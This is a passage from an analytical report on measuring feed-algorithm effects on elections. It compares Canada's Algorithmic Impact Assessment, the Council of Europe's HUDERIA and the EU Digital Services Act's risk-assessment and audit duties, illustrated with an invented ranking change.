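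This average effect is almost exactly the size that the 2020 experiments could not detect, so a few weeks on a chronological feed may have had a similar effect or none. The two sets of results therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest.

Side effects matter to any assessor proposing a remedy. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day, while time on X rose by about 19. In 2020 Zuckerberg had ruled out a broader limit on reshares if it would materially reduce interactions, and these figures suggest that some remedies would reduce engagement very little. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds had extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably made the effects look smaller than they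 would be if a platform changed its own ranking.

### Switching the algorithm on is different from switching it off

In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to stay on one of the two, picked at random, for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could study both people who lost the algorithm and people who gained it.

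| Effect in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the figures in the left-hand column is likely to be due to chance, but every figure in the right-hand column could be. Neither switch affected affective polarisation or party loyalty, so measuring only those outcomes would have shown no political effect.

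The last row suggests why the two columns differ. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while posts from news outlets made up 26.7% and 11.3%. Some people who gained the algorithm began to follow the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so their chronological feeds would now contain about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who lost the algorithm had presumably gone through the same process years earlier and still followed the same accounts.

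The result for switching the algorithm on depends on only about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They were older and better educated than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and found the same result, but they could not adjust for personality. People who turn an algorithm off may react to it unusually. The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

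If this explanation is right, assessors should read the 2020 experiments differently, because those experiments took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. It is also a reason to test a ranking before launch. A holdback group drawn on the first day, like Twitter's in 2016, consists of people whom the new ranking has never influenced. A comparison with people moved back to the old ranking three years later will tend to make the new ranking look harmless, because it has already influenced them.

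### Which feed counts as undistorted

Every amplification figure depends on its baseline. In the invented example the baseline was the old ranking, and the change favoured Party A. Suppose the platform also kept some users on a chronological feed, where Party A's posts reached 20% of people and Party B's reached 8%. Measured against that feed, the new ranking cuts Party A's reach by 10% and raises Party B's by 38%. Quoting the platform's figures accurately, Party A's lawyers could say that the change only repaired some of the damage the old ranking had done to their party, while Party B's could say that their opponents had received a 50% boost.

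Researchers often use the chronological feed as a neutral baseline, mainly because it is simple and nobody has to decide what is relevant. But it favors the accounts that post most. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) found that news outlets lost more exposure than any other accounts when Twitter's algorithm replaced the chronological order, probably because outlets post so often. A political party could likewise increase its reach in a chronological feed by posting every ten minutes, and most people would consider that a distortion. The feed also depends on which accounts people follow, and the X experiment showed that the algorithm partly shapes those choices.

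Results for Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm amplified his posts far more than anyone else's compared with the chronological feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) instead compared partisan test accounts with politically balanced ones, all set up before the 2024 US election. On the left-leaning accounts, Musk was among the people whose posts the algorithm had reduced most relative to the balanced accounts. The studies cover different dates, but both findings could hold at the same time if the platform amplified Musk's posts for everyone, but somewhat less for left-leaning users.

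Most audits of Twitter and X have found some tilt to the right, though they disagree about its size. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents in place of human volunteers to compare X's algorithmic feed with the feed of followed accounts. The algorithm showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), which studied the 2022 US midterm elections, found a slight shift to the right. The difference between following left-leaning and right-leaning accounts was about 13 times as large as the difference between the two feeds. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the algorithm showed people less news and may have made the remaining news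 more moderate.

The timing of a test can matter as much as the baseline. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed month by month. The feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but increased them in about a third of the months. A four-week test could therefore find an increase even though the average effect is a decrease, and a company that ran several tests could report only the result it preferred.

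No experiment can settle which baseline is right, because that depends on what a fair feed would be. Equal reach for every party, reach in proportion to votes, and no change from last year are all defensible standards, and they conflict. An assessor can at least choose one in writing before seeing any results, then report the results against the others as well. Academics call choosing in advance preregistration and now expect it of large experiments, but no platform has to do it for a change to its feed.

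### Small effects and close elections

The feed experiments are far smaller than Facebook's 2010 experiment on election reminders. According to Cunningham, the designers of the 2020 chronological feed study chose a sample large enough to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in how people voted. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin that year, each by less than 0.7 points. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a shift of 0.2 points in an evenly divided electorate would take survey answers from a million people in each group.

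A feed could decide a close election without any feasible experiment detecting it. That possibility alone doesn't justify banning a feature, since a television debate or rain on polling day could also decide a close election. A law that forbade any feature capable of moving 537 votes, the margin in Florida in 2000, would forbid every feature with millions of users. A regulator can reasonably ask whether a feature pushes consistently in one political direction, and exposure data can answer that. The regulator could, for example, require a company to explain any change that amplifies one party much more than another, without trying to prove that anyone voted differently.

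Effects may also build up. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, far more than the 0.03 measured here. Cunningham points out that the 2020 experiments changed one person's feed for a few weeks and left everyone else's unchanged. He guessed that, with longer exposure and the influence of friends, the full effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, or 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

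He still doubted that social media was the main cause. American polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people who were rarely online, and other countries show no consistent rise. The multiplier is a rough guess, as he says, and it applies just as well to an effect of zero. It is useful for showing how little a null result from a short experiment rules out.

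Experiments that randomise individual users cannot measure some of the build-up, such as the turn to attacks that European parties described to Facebook. Milli and colleagues note that the 2020 experiments could not capture changes in what people choose to post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials suit individual outcomes but are a poor way to find the causes of society-wide ones, such as polarisation.

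Researchers can instead compare a country before and after a change, using a forecast in place of a holdback group. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) did this for three changes to Facebook's ranking over periods of one to four years, and found that the total volume of political posts in people's feeds changed by less than 1%. This method covers years instead of weeks, but it depends on an accurate forecast of what would have happened without the change, in this case through a pandemic and a presidential election.

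### Who can run the test

Only a platform can run the experiment in the worked example on millions of people whenever it likes. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that real-world tests of platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rarely given.

Collaboration with a platform also raises doubts about the results. Meta funded the 2020 project, and 12 of the co-authors on the chronological feed article were from the company, according to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics works. Meta says it had no right to approve the article before publication. Nobody has shown that Meta altered its feed to influence the results, and it had an obvious other reason for the emergency measures. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could alter its feed for that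 purpose if it knew researchers were studying it.

Browser extensions let researchers run feed experiments without the company's permission, but they reach only a few thousand paid volunteers on desktop computers. They can reorder a feed and add posts to it, but researchers cannot choose from the platform's full stock of posts. The X experiment had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. Test accounts and AI agents cost less and can measure exposure well enough, but they cannot show whether a feed changes people's opinions.

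The results also go out of date quickly. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that the 2020 experiment came before Instagram's big shift towards algorithmic recommendations in the summer of 2021, and that the feed it studied no longer existed by the time the results were published in 2023. Repeating the test after each major change would solve this, but only the company knows when those changes happen, and it has no obligation to tell the public what it finds.

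## Canada's scored questionnaire and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA

A platform that knows its new ranking gave Party A 50% more reach and Party B only 10% more still has to decide how serious the difference is and what to do about it. Canada's federal government and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, have both published general methods for such decisions. Canada's method is a questionnaire whose score determines what a department must do. The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, guides a discussion, and the participants decide what to do as a result.

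### How Canada calculates the score

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, sets management rules for Canada's civil service. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make or support decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to software that recommends whether to approve a benefit claim, even if an officer makes the final decision, but not to a chatbot that only directs people to government websites.

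The assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The points from the risk questions make up the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off the raw score. If it earns fewer, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels:

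| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Who makes the final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

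The three right-hand columns show the requirements as they stood in 2024. Staff training and public notices also become more demanding as the level rises. In June 2025 the Canadian government strengthened the rules on transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

At Levels III and IV, the directive requires assessment and action, and the deputy head or the ministers can stop a system by refusing approval. However, this power covers only the government's own systems. The 2024 text also excluded the Office of the Chief Electoral Officer, which runs federal elections. There is a good reason to keep ministers from supervising that office, but the exclusion meant that the body whose software most directly concerns voting did not have to assess it. Officials recommended ending the exclusion in the Government of Canada's *Overview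 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

### The ranking change as a score

The directive would not apply to the invented ranking change, because a social network is not a department and the order of posts is not an administrative decision. But the Government of Canada publishes its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* under an open licence, so the platform's engineers could fill it in voluntarily. Suppose they do so for the change, which moves a post up the feed when a user's friends have commented on it. The maximum scores below are Canada's, and the engineers' scores are invented.

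| Area | Maximum | Ranking change |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 11 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 12 |
| Decision | 8 | 0 |
| Impact | 52 | 20 |
| Data | 55 | 33 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 88 |

The "decision" area covers the type of government decision, so the feed scores zero there. The total of 88 points is 52% of the maximum, which puts the change at Level III.

The engineers then turn to mitigation. If they earned 62 of the 77 points, they would just pass the 80% threshold, and the deduction would lower the score to 74.8 points, or 44%, which is Level II. With 61 points they would get no deduction and stay at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The feature could not launch at that level, because nobody can personally approve the order of posts in ten million feeds.

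The engineers could earn that point without consulting anyone outside the company, because consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the other 67 are 87% of the total, which is above the threshold. They could also lower the score with measures unrelated to politics, such as better audit trails and stricter handling of personal data, because the deduction applies to the whole raw score.

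The scoring also gives more weight to data than to effects. A system with the worst answer to every question about impact, and no points anywhere else, would score 31% and count as moderate. If the platform dropped personalisation and showed everyone the same list of the most discussed political posts, it would need much less personal data. Its data score might then fall from 33 to 10 and its total to 65 points, or 38%. That is Level II even without a deduction, though the list could favour Party A just as much as the personalised feed did.

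The impact questions cover rights and freedoms, equality, privacy, health, economic interests, the environment and how long a decision's effects last. None of the published areas is about elections or public debate. The engineers could count the gap between the parties as an effect on rights and freedoms. But a question in this area is worth 2.6 points on average and a level spans about 42 points, so even a very bad finding about an election would rarely change the level.

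A team that doesn't know the answer to a question has to pick the option with the lowest score. This rule is backwards for political effects. Until the platform runs its amplification test, it doesn't know whether the change favours a party, so it gets the lowest score on that question. Running the test can only raise that score. Metcalf and colleagues warned that companies have an incentive not to look for harm, and this rule would give them another.

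These problems matter less for the decisions Canada's questionnaire was designed for. A department that automates benefit claims can usually find out whom it refuses and how long an appeal takes, and the applicants know they have been refused.

### What departments publish

A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It must publish the final version in English and French. This is a large advantage over the GDPR, which lets a company keep its DPIA private, and over Meta's Privacy Review Statements.

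One example is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage claims processing. The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I and meant no expert review and no notice to the people affected. Readers can check the individual answers, one of which describes the system with an option for software that can "personalize, and serve specific content for specific contexts". That description would fit a social media feed equally well.

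Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, published in the tool's early years, cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

In November 2025 the government added a public register of the AI systems its departments use. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. They counted the systems by type and coded the descriptions for what they revealed about the software, the organisation around it and its users. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use by staff. The entries generally described the technology and its expected efficiency but left out how much discretion officials kept, what training they received and how they dealt with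 uncertain results.

These omissions matter to anyone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant could learn from the register that a department uses software to sort files and which company supplied it, but not whether an officer may overrule it or how often it is wrong. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries, not the systems themselves, so a department may train its staff well but have no field in which to record it. Adding one would be easy. The register is also separate from the impact assessments, which contain questions about audit trails and appeals.

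A similar register of feed changes would need to show who can alter the ranking weights and how uncertain the company is about the effects. Otherwise the public might learn only that a platform uses machine learning to show people relevant posts.

### HUDERIA's four parts

HUDERIA is a method that governments and companies can use to assess the harm an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, a proposal that Britain's Alan Turing Institute submitted in 2021. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the method and the first set of supporting materials.

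The first part is a context-based risk analysis. The team records the system's purpose, its data and the people it may affect, and looks for risk factors in the setting, the design and the way the organisation will run it. HUDERIA's examples of systems with worldwide reach include a social media recommender that personalises news. The team then lists possible harms using a catalogue of 17 areas of concern, including democracy.

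The invented ranking change is hard to classify even with this catalogue. The entry on democracy gives three ways in which AI could damage elections and public debate: deception or false information, manipulation, and intimidation or control of people's behaviour. Party A's extra reach may involve none of them, since its posts could be truthful and the engineers could have had no political aim. But the entry also treats fair access to public debate as part of democracy, and its examples are not exhaustive, so a careful team would include the gap between the parties, though a hurried team might miss it by checking only the three examples.

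This part ends with triage, when the team can continue, abandon the project because it is incompatible with rights or democracy, or skip the remaining parts because the harms look insignificant or unlikely. The team uses a set of "zero questions" to help decide whether to use AI at all. For the ranking change, it would ask whether the old ranking already did the job well enough and whether the effects are fair to all the affected groups. It could answer the second question directly from the amplification figures.

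The second part is stakeholder engagement, which the team may omit. The team identifies the people the system affects, considers how its own background might limit what it notices, sets objectives, chooses a method of consultation and carries it out. It should try to include people who are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. This is sensible for a system that handles benefit claims, but it could leave out political party staff, who are neither vulnerable nor short of influence and who told Facebook's researchers in 2019 that the feed rewarded attacks. A team would have to remember that stakeholders also include those who may affect the system, as parties do.

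In the third part, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could come about and then rates it on four variables:

- scale, the seriousness of the harm;
- scope, the number of people affected and the length of time;
- reversibility, how far people could return to their earlier situation;
- probability, the likelihood that the harm will happen.

The fourth part is the mitigation plan. The order of preference is to avoid a harm, reduce it, restore people to their previous position and, as a last resort, compensate them. The platform could avoid the harm by exempting political posts from the new ranking, or reduce it by giving friends' comments less weight. It could restore the old ranking in an afternoon, but that would not undo the new ranking's effect on an election that had already taken place, and it is hard to imagine what compensation would make up for Party B's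 lost exposure. So for this kind of harm, the plan has to be in effect before polling day.

### Two ratings of the same change

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables. A team can use numbers, a matrix or a written judgement. Suppose the platform's engineers rate each variable from 1 to 4, with 4 as the worst, and multiply the ratings. They first have to decide what the harm is, and they could reasonably describe it in at least two ways.

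| | One party reaches many more voters | The change decides an election |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2 | 4 |
| Scope | 4 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 4 |
| Probability | 4 | 1 |
| Product | 32 | 64 |

By this method, the risk of deciding an election is the more serious one, with twice the score. But if the engineers follow the triage advice that a review can end when a harm is unlikely, they will drop that risk first. The remaining harm would be almost certain but easy to reverse, so they could fairly call it moderate. Both procedures are compatible with HUDERIA, and the amplification figures are the same in each.

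HUDERIA does contain one piece of advice that Canada's questionnaire lacks. For human rights, a team may give weight to severe harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it may look at wide and long-lasting effects on institutions and society. An assessor who considered one voter at a time would miss the 12,000 votes in the earlier turnout reminder example, and this advice would at least lead the assessor to add them up.

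### What the number adds

Canada's score has the advantage of triggering obligations automatically. A manager whose system is rated Level III cannot dismiss expert review as a waste of time, whereas a HUDERIA team can do so and still have followed the method. Scores also allow quick sorting, which helps a company that, like Meta in 2023, reviews 1,200 changes a month and cannot discuss each one at length.

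The score still depends on judgement. Officials used theirs when they decided that data should be worth more points than impact, and the team uses its own when it answers the questions. Publication helps because outsiders can see the weights and argue about them. But a figure of 44% looks like a measurement, and few readers will go back to find that it depended on a single mitigation point. Research Money reported an early criticism that the score leaves room for interpretation.

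Scores from different years are not comparable either, because the number of questions has changed. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

A total score is probably the wrong measure for political distortion. A rule could instead require an outside review whenever a change amplified one large party by, say, 20 percentage points more than its main rival, regardless of the other answers on the questionnaire, so good privacy practices could not offset the result. The threshold would be arbitrary, but the company would have to measure amplification to know whether it had crossed it.

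### HUDERIA's legal status

In 2018 Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official who had worked on the GDPR, proposed a three-level assessment of AI's effects on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. Parliaments would examine a new technology to decide what laws it needed. Developers and users would have a legal duty to assess their own systems. Individuals would have a right to an explanation of how an AI system affected them, even if the system did not process personal data.

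HUDERIA covers the same three subjects, but developers, users and authorities can choose whether to adopt it. Nemitz's parliamentary level of assessment might suit the ranking change best, because a parliament can consider the electorate as a whole. But its members would have a strong interest in which party the feed favoured.

The Council of Europe stresses that HUDERIA is not mandatory and has no legal effect. The method is meant to be compatible with the organisation's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, but it is neither an official interpretation of the treaty nor a means of implementing it. A country could ratify the treaty and use a different method, provided it met the treaty's baseline for managing risks.

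The treaty is less strict about companies than about governments. According to the text on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, countries must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by private actors working for them. For other private actors, such as social networks, countries must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and each country declares how it will do so.

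The treaty is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Canada, of which only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so at least three member countries still have to ratify.

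The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its own AI Act, and noted that other EU laws may contribute. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. A platform could argue that it intended its ranking to keep people reading. More ratifications alone would therefore not oblige a platform to assess the invented change for its political effects.

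### Who takes part and when the review reopens

Canadian departments must consult government lawyers from the concept stage, and the guidance also directs them to their own privacy officials and diversity specialists. People outside government take part mainly as expert reviewers of systems rated Level II or higher. These reviewers can be academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations or paid contractors, and the department publishes their review or a summary. HUDERIA puts more emphasis on the people affected but gives them no right to be heard.

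Canada assigns responsibility much more clearly than HUDERIA does. An assistant deputy minister, or someone else the deputy head names, must complete and publish the assessment, and at the upper levels a named authority approves the system. If the Treasury Board discovers non-compliance, it can use any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows. HUDERIA advises assigning responsibility for each mitigation measure to a particular person or unit. It does not specify who approves the launch, and the supporting section on roles and responsibilities was still to come when the Council of Europe published the method in April 2026.

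Canadian departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The government's guide on scope lists an upgrade to the software's analytical abilities, or a new group of clients, as a significant modification. Routine maintenance doesn't count, and neither does retraining a model if it works much the same afterward. Facebook's 2018 decision to give a comment 30 times the points of a like would presumably count. A long series of small adjustments might not, even if together they had the same effect.

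Under HUDERIA, a team should also review a system again if the law, the social setting or people's behaviour changes. This suits elections well, since a ranking that was harmless in March may need a new assessment in September if the government has called an election or parties have learned to write posts that provoke arguments. Under Canada's rules, neither event alone would require an update before the next scheduled review.

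### Whether templates help people spot harm

Most of these designs assume that structured questions lead people to notice harms they would otherwise miss, but evidence on this is limited. In March 2023, Johnson and Heidari's *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* tested three templates on 38 university students taking an AI ethics course. The templates were Canada's questionnaire, one from Microsoft and one from a council of US federal technology officials.

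The students worked in teams of three or four and played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team used one template to assess an imaginary video chatbot, either a general-purpose product or a tool for interviewing job applicants. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise, all within an 80-minute class.

Half of the participants changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some began to mention effects on people who would never use the product, such as job losses, which nobody had listed beforehand. More of them suggested specific remedies instead of just naming problems.

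The issues students noticed depended heavily on which template they had. All five students who listed stereotyping as a new concern had used Microsoft's template, which prompts users to consider it. Several students became concerned about children after using the American template, the only one with a question about them. Students with Canada's questionnaire mentioned audit trails, which appear in its questions.

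The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance. No group simply discussed the product for the same length of time, so some of the change may have come from talking to teammates. The students had no experience in the industries involved, and nobody could check whether they had identified the harms that a real product would cause. But discussion alone does not easily explain the link between the questions and the new concerns, because that link differed from one template to another.

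A general questionnaire is unlikely to reveal democratic harm by itself. An engineer working through Canada's questions would probably think about privacy, fairness and appeals. An engineer using HUDERIA's catalogue would at least see the word "democracy", and would probably think of deepfakes and disinformation, which are close to its examples. Neither would check whether one party gained more reach than another unless the template included that question.

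## The Digital Services Act: platforms assess their own risks to elections

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) names elections as a risk and requires the largest platforms to assess it every year, act on what they find and publish the results. By comparison, Canada's questionnaire has no section on elections, and HUDERIA is not binding. The DSA comes closer than any other law to a compulsory impact assessment for democratic harm, but the platforms do the assessing themselves, and their reports so far contain little that outsiders can check.

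The duty applies to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. The duty starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, which was the end of August 2023 for the first 19 services.

### What a platform must assess

Article 34 of the adopted Act requires each company to look for risks that come from the design of its service, its algorithms or the way people use the service. Every assessment must cover a list of harms, including illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to minors and public health, and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".

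This wording removes the biggest obstacle to using a DPIA for elections. The assessor no longer needs to identify a person whose rights the feature has put at risk, because a shift of 12,000 votes counts as a harm in itself. The company must also consider how its recommender system affects each risk, and whether the risk differs between countries or languages.

The DSA's duty to assess risk is also harder to avoid than the GDPR's. Under the GDPR, a controller decides for itself whether the risk is high enough to need a DPIA, whereas the DSA requires an assessment from every service above a certain size, even if the platform thinks its feed is harmless.

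A yearly review can miss a feature that a company launches and withdraws between two reports, so Article 34 also requires an assessment before the launch of anything "likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". This is the closest counterpart to the GDPR's rule that the DPIA comes first, but it's weaker because the Act doesn't define "critical" and the company makes the first judgement. The trigger also refers only to risks the company has already identified. If last year's report described the risk to elections as foreign governments running fake accounts, an engineer could truthfully say that giving more weight to friends' comments has nothing to do with fake accounts.

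Facebook's 2018 feed change would probably have needed such a review, because it reordered the feed for everybody at once. A series of small adjustments could go unreviewed, as it could under Canada's rules.

The DSA calls for stronger evidence than the GDPR, which sets no standard for it. Under its preamble, companies should use the best available information and scientific insights, and test their assumptions with the groups the risks affect most. They should also involve users' representatives, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate", the same phrase that lets companies avoid consulting people about a DPIA under the GDPR.

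### Acting on the findings

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. Its 11 examples include testing and changing recommender systems and labelling deepfakes, but each company chooses its own measures. The company also has to consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, so it could not easily justify suppressing political argument in general to protect an election.

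This is a duty to act, and it applies to every systemic risk in the assessment. But the DSA has no equivalent of the GDPR's prior consultation, which requires a company to wait for the authority's advice if a high risk remains. A platform sends its assessment to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it has its EU base, and Articles 34 and 35 allow it to launch the feature the same day.

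In a crisis, the Act allows the Commission to order platforms to assess how far they are contributing to it and to take measures for up to three months, which it can extend by up to three more. The company chooses the measures. A crisis means a serious threat to public security or public health, so a feed that favoured one party before an otherwise ordinary election would not qualify. Outside a crisis, the Commission has to rely on investigations and fines, which take longer than an election campaign.

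Only the Commission enforces these duties. National regulators share information and help prepare for elections, but they cannot penalise a platform for a poor election assessment. The Commission has its own political interests in European elections, which makes it an awkward judge of these assessments and exposes it to accusations of censorship.

Unlike Facebook's American privacy order, Article 35 doesn't require a list of rejected safeguards, so a platform can describe the measures it took without mentioning a better one it turned down.

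### Auditors and compliance officers

Article 37 adds an outside check that the GDPR lacks. At least once a year, an independent audit firm must examine whether the platform is meeting its obligations, including the duties to assess and reduce risks. The platform pays for the audit, so to limit the conflict of interest, the firm may not have sold it other services on the same matters in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years and may not take a fee that depends on the result.

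The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". In the last two cases, the auditor also recommends specific changes, and the company has one month to respond in writing. It can refuse a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

The auditors have been tougher than Facebook's privacy assessor was before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, they audited 19 services in 2024 and reached some negative conclusions about all of them except Wikipedia. An audit covers dozens of duties, from complaint handling to advertising archives, so a negative conclusion may not concern elections.

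A negative opinion doesn't force a company to change, either; the Commission decides what happens next. In 2026 the pornography site Pornhub again refused to check users' ages across its whole site, arguing that the checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

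Article 41 requires the company to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations. Their head reports directly to the management body, can warn it about risks and non-compliance, and cannot be dismissed without its approval. The GDPR protects data protection officers somewhat better, since a controller may not dismiss them for doing their job. But the DSA demands more of management, which must approve the company's strategy on systemic risks at least once a year. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about the risks.

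An employee who learned in 2019 that parties were blaming the feed for their attacks could now take the report to the compliance officer, who would have to make sure that the company identified the risk and took measures against it. But Article 41 gives the officer no power to block a launch, as Meta's privacy reviewers long could in practice.

### What the public gets to read

Article 42 requires companies to publish the results of the assessment, the measures they took, the audit report and their response to it. The GDPR has no comparable rule for DPIAs. A company may remove confidential information from the public version, or details that could weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must send the regulators the full version and explain the removals.

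The delay is a bigger problem than the deletions. Companies have three months to publish after they receive the audit report, and the audit comes after the assessment. The first 19 services had to assess their risks by the end of August 2023, but the first reports only became public in November 2024. Europeans therefore elected a new Parliament in June 2024 without being able to read the platforms' assessments of their risks to the election.

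| | GDPR | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Any organisation whose data processing probably poses a high risk | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Harm in question | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | The same kind of harm, plus elections, public debate and others |
| Timing | Before processing starts | Yearly, and before launches with a "critical impact" |
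| Outside check | The data protection authority, if the controller reports a high remaining risk | A yearly audit, and the Commission |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with deletions |
| Compulsory wait before launch | Yes, if a high risk remains | No |

Many features will need both reviews. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), finalised in September, advise that a DPIA is likely to be mandatory where a platform has identified systemic risks. They also leave open the possibility that showing someone particular content through a recommender system is a "decision" about that person under the GDPR, especially if it can have serious consequences. This weakens the argument that a feed only orders posts and makes no decisions about people.

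Combining the two laws could fill some of the gaps in each. The DSA requires platforms to assess their effects on elections and publish the results, while the GDPR can require them to wait before launching a feature and lets authorities ban the data processing behind it. The combination would depend on a data protection authority being willing to treat distorted political debate as a risk to people's rights, and the authorities that halted Facebook's election reminders showed little sign of this.

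### The 2024 election guidelines

Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 explains what a platform should do before an election. The European Commission published its *Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) to address this, about two months before the European elections of June 2024. The guidelines contain non-binding recommendations.

Much of the advice reads like a response to Facebook's experience in 2020, when the company broke up its civic integrity team about a month after the American election. Platforms should consider setting up a dedicated team before each election, with people who know the country and its languages. Depending on the risk, the measures should start one to six months before the electoral period and continue for at least a month after the vote.

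For recommender systems, the Commission recommends giving users real control over their feeds, reducing the prominence of election disinformation and regularly assessing the effects of the ranking. It also suggests that outsiders deliberately attack the system to find biases and weaknesses, and that platforms develop performance metrics, for example with A/B tests, the kind of randomised comparison that produced the amplification figures.

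In its guidelines, the Commission recommends A/B tests for measuring whether mitigation measures work. A company that sees no problem with its ranking has no mitigation measure to test, so it can follow the guidelines without measuring each party's reach. In the closest passage, which is about moderation, the Commission asks platforms to show that their decisions about removing content don't affect the equality of candidates, but a ranking change can affect that equality without removing any posts.

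The guidelines are more specific about generative AI. A platform whose service can produce deceptive content should test it with outside experts on election questions before release, then release it in stages. It should track how accurately the system answers election questions, base the answers on official sources where possible, and warn users that the answers may be wrong. Platforms that spread AI content made elsewhere should label deepfakes and keep the label attached when people share them.

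The Commission suggests banners, pop-ups and links that tell people where and how to vote, to raise turnout and prevent false information about voting. This conflicts with the data protection cases, as Spain's data protection authority suspended two Meta features of this kind that same spring. A banner that records nothing about who saw or clicked on it would probably satisfy both institutions, but nobody could then check whether it had reached voters evenly.

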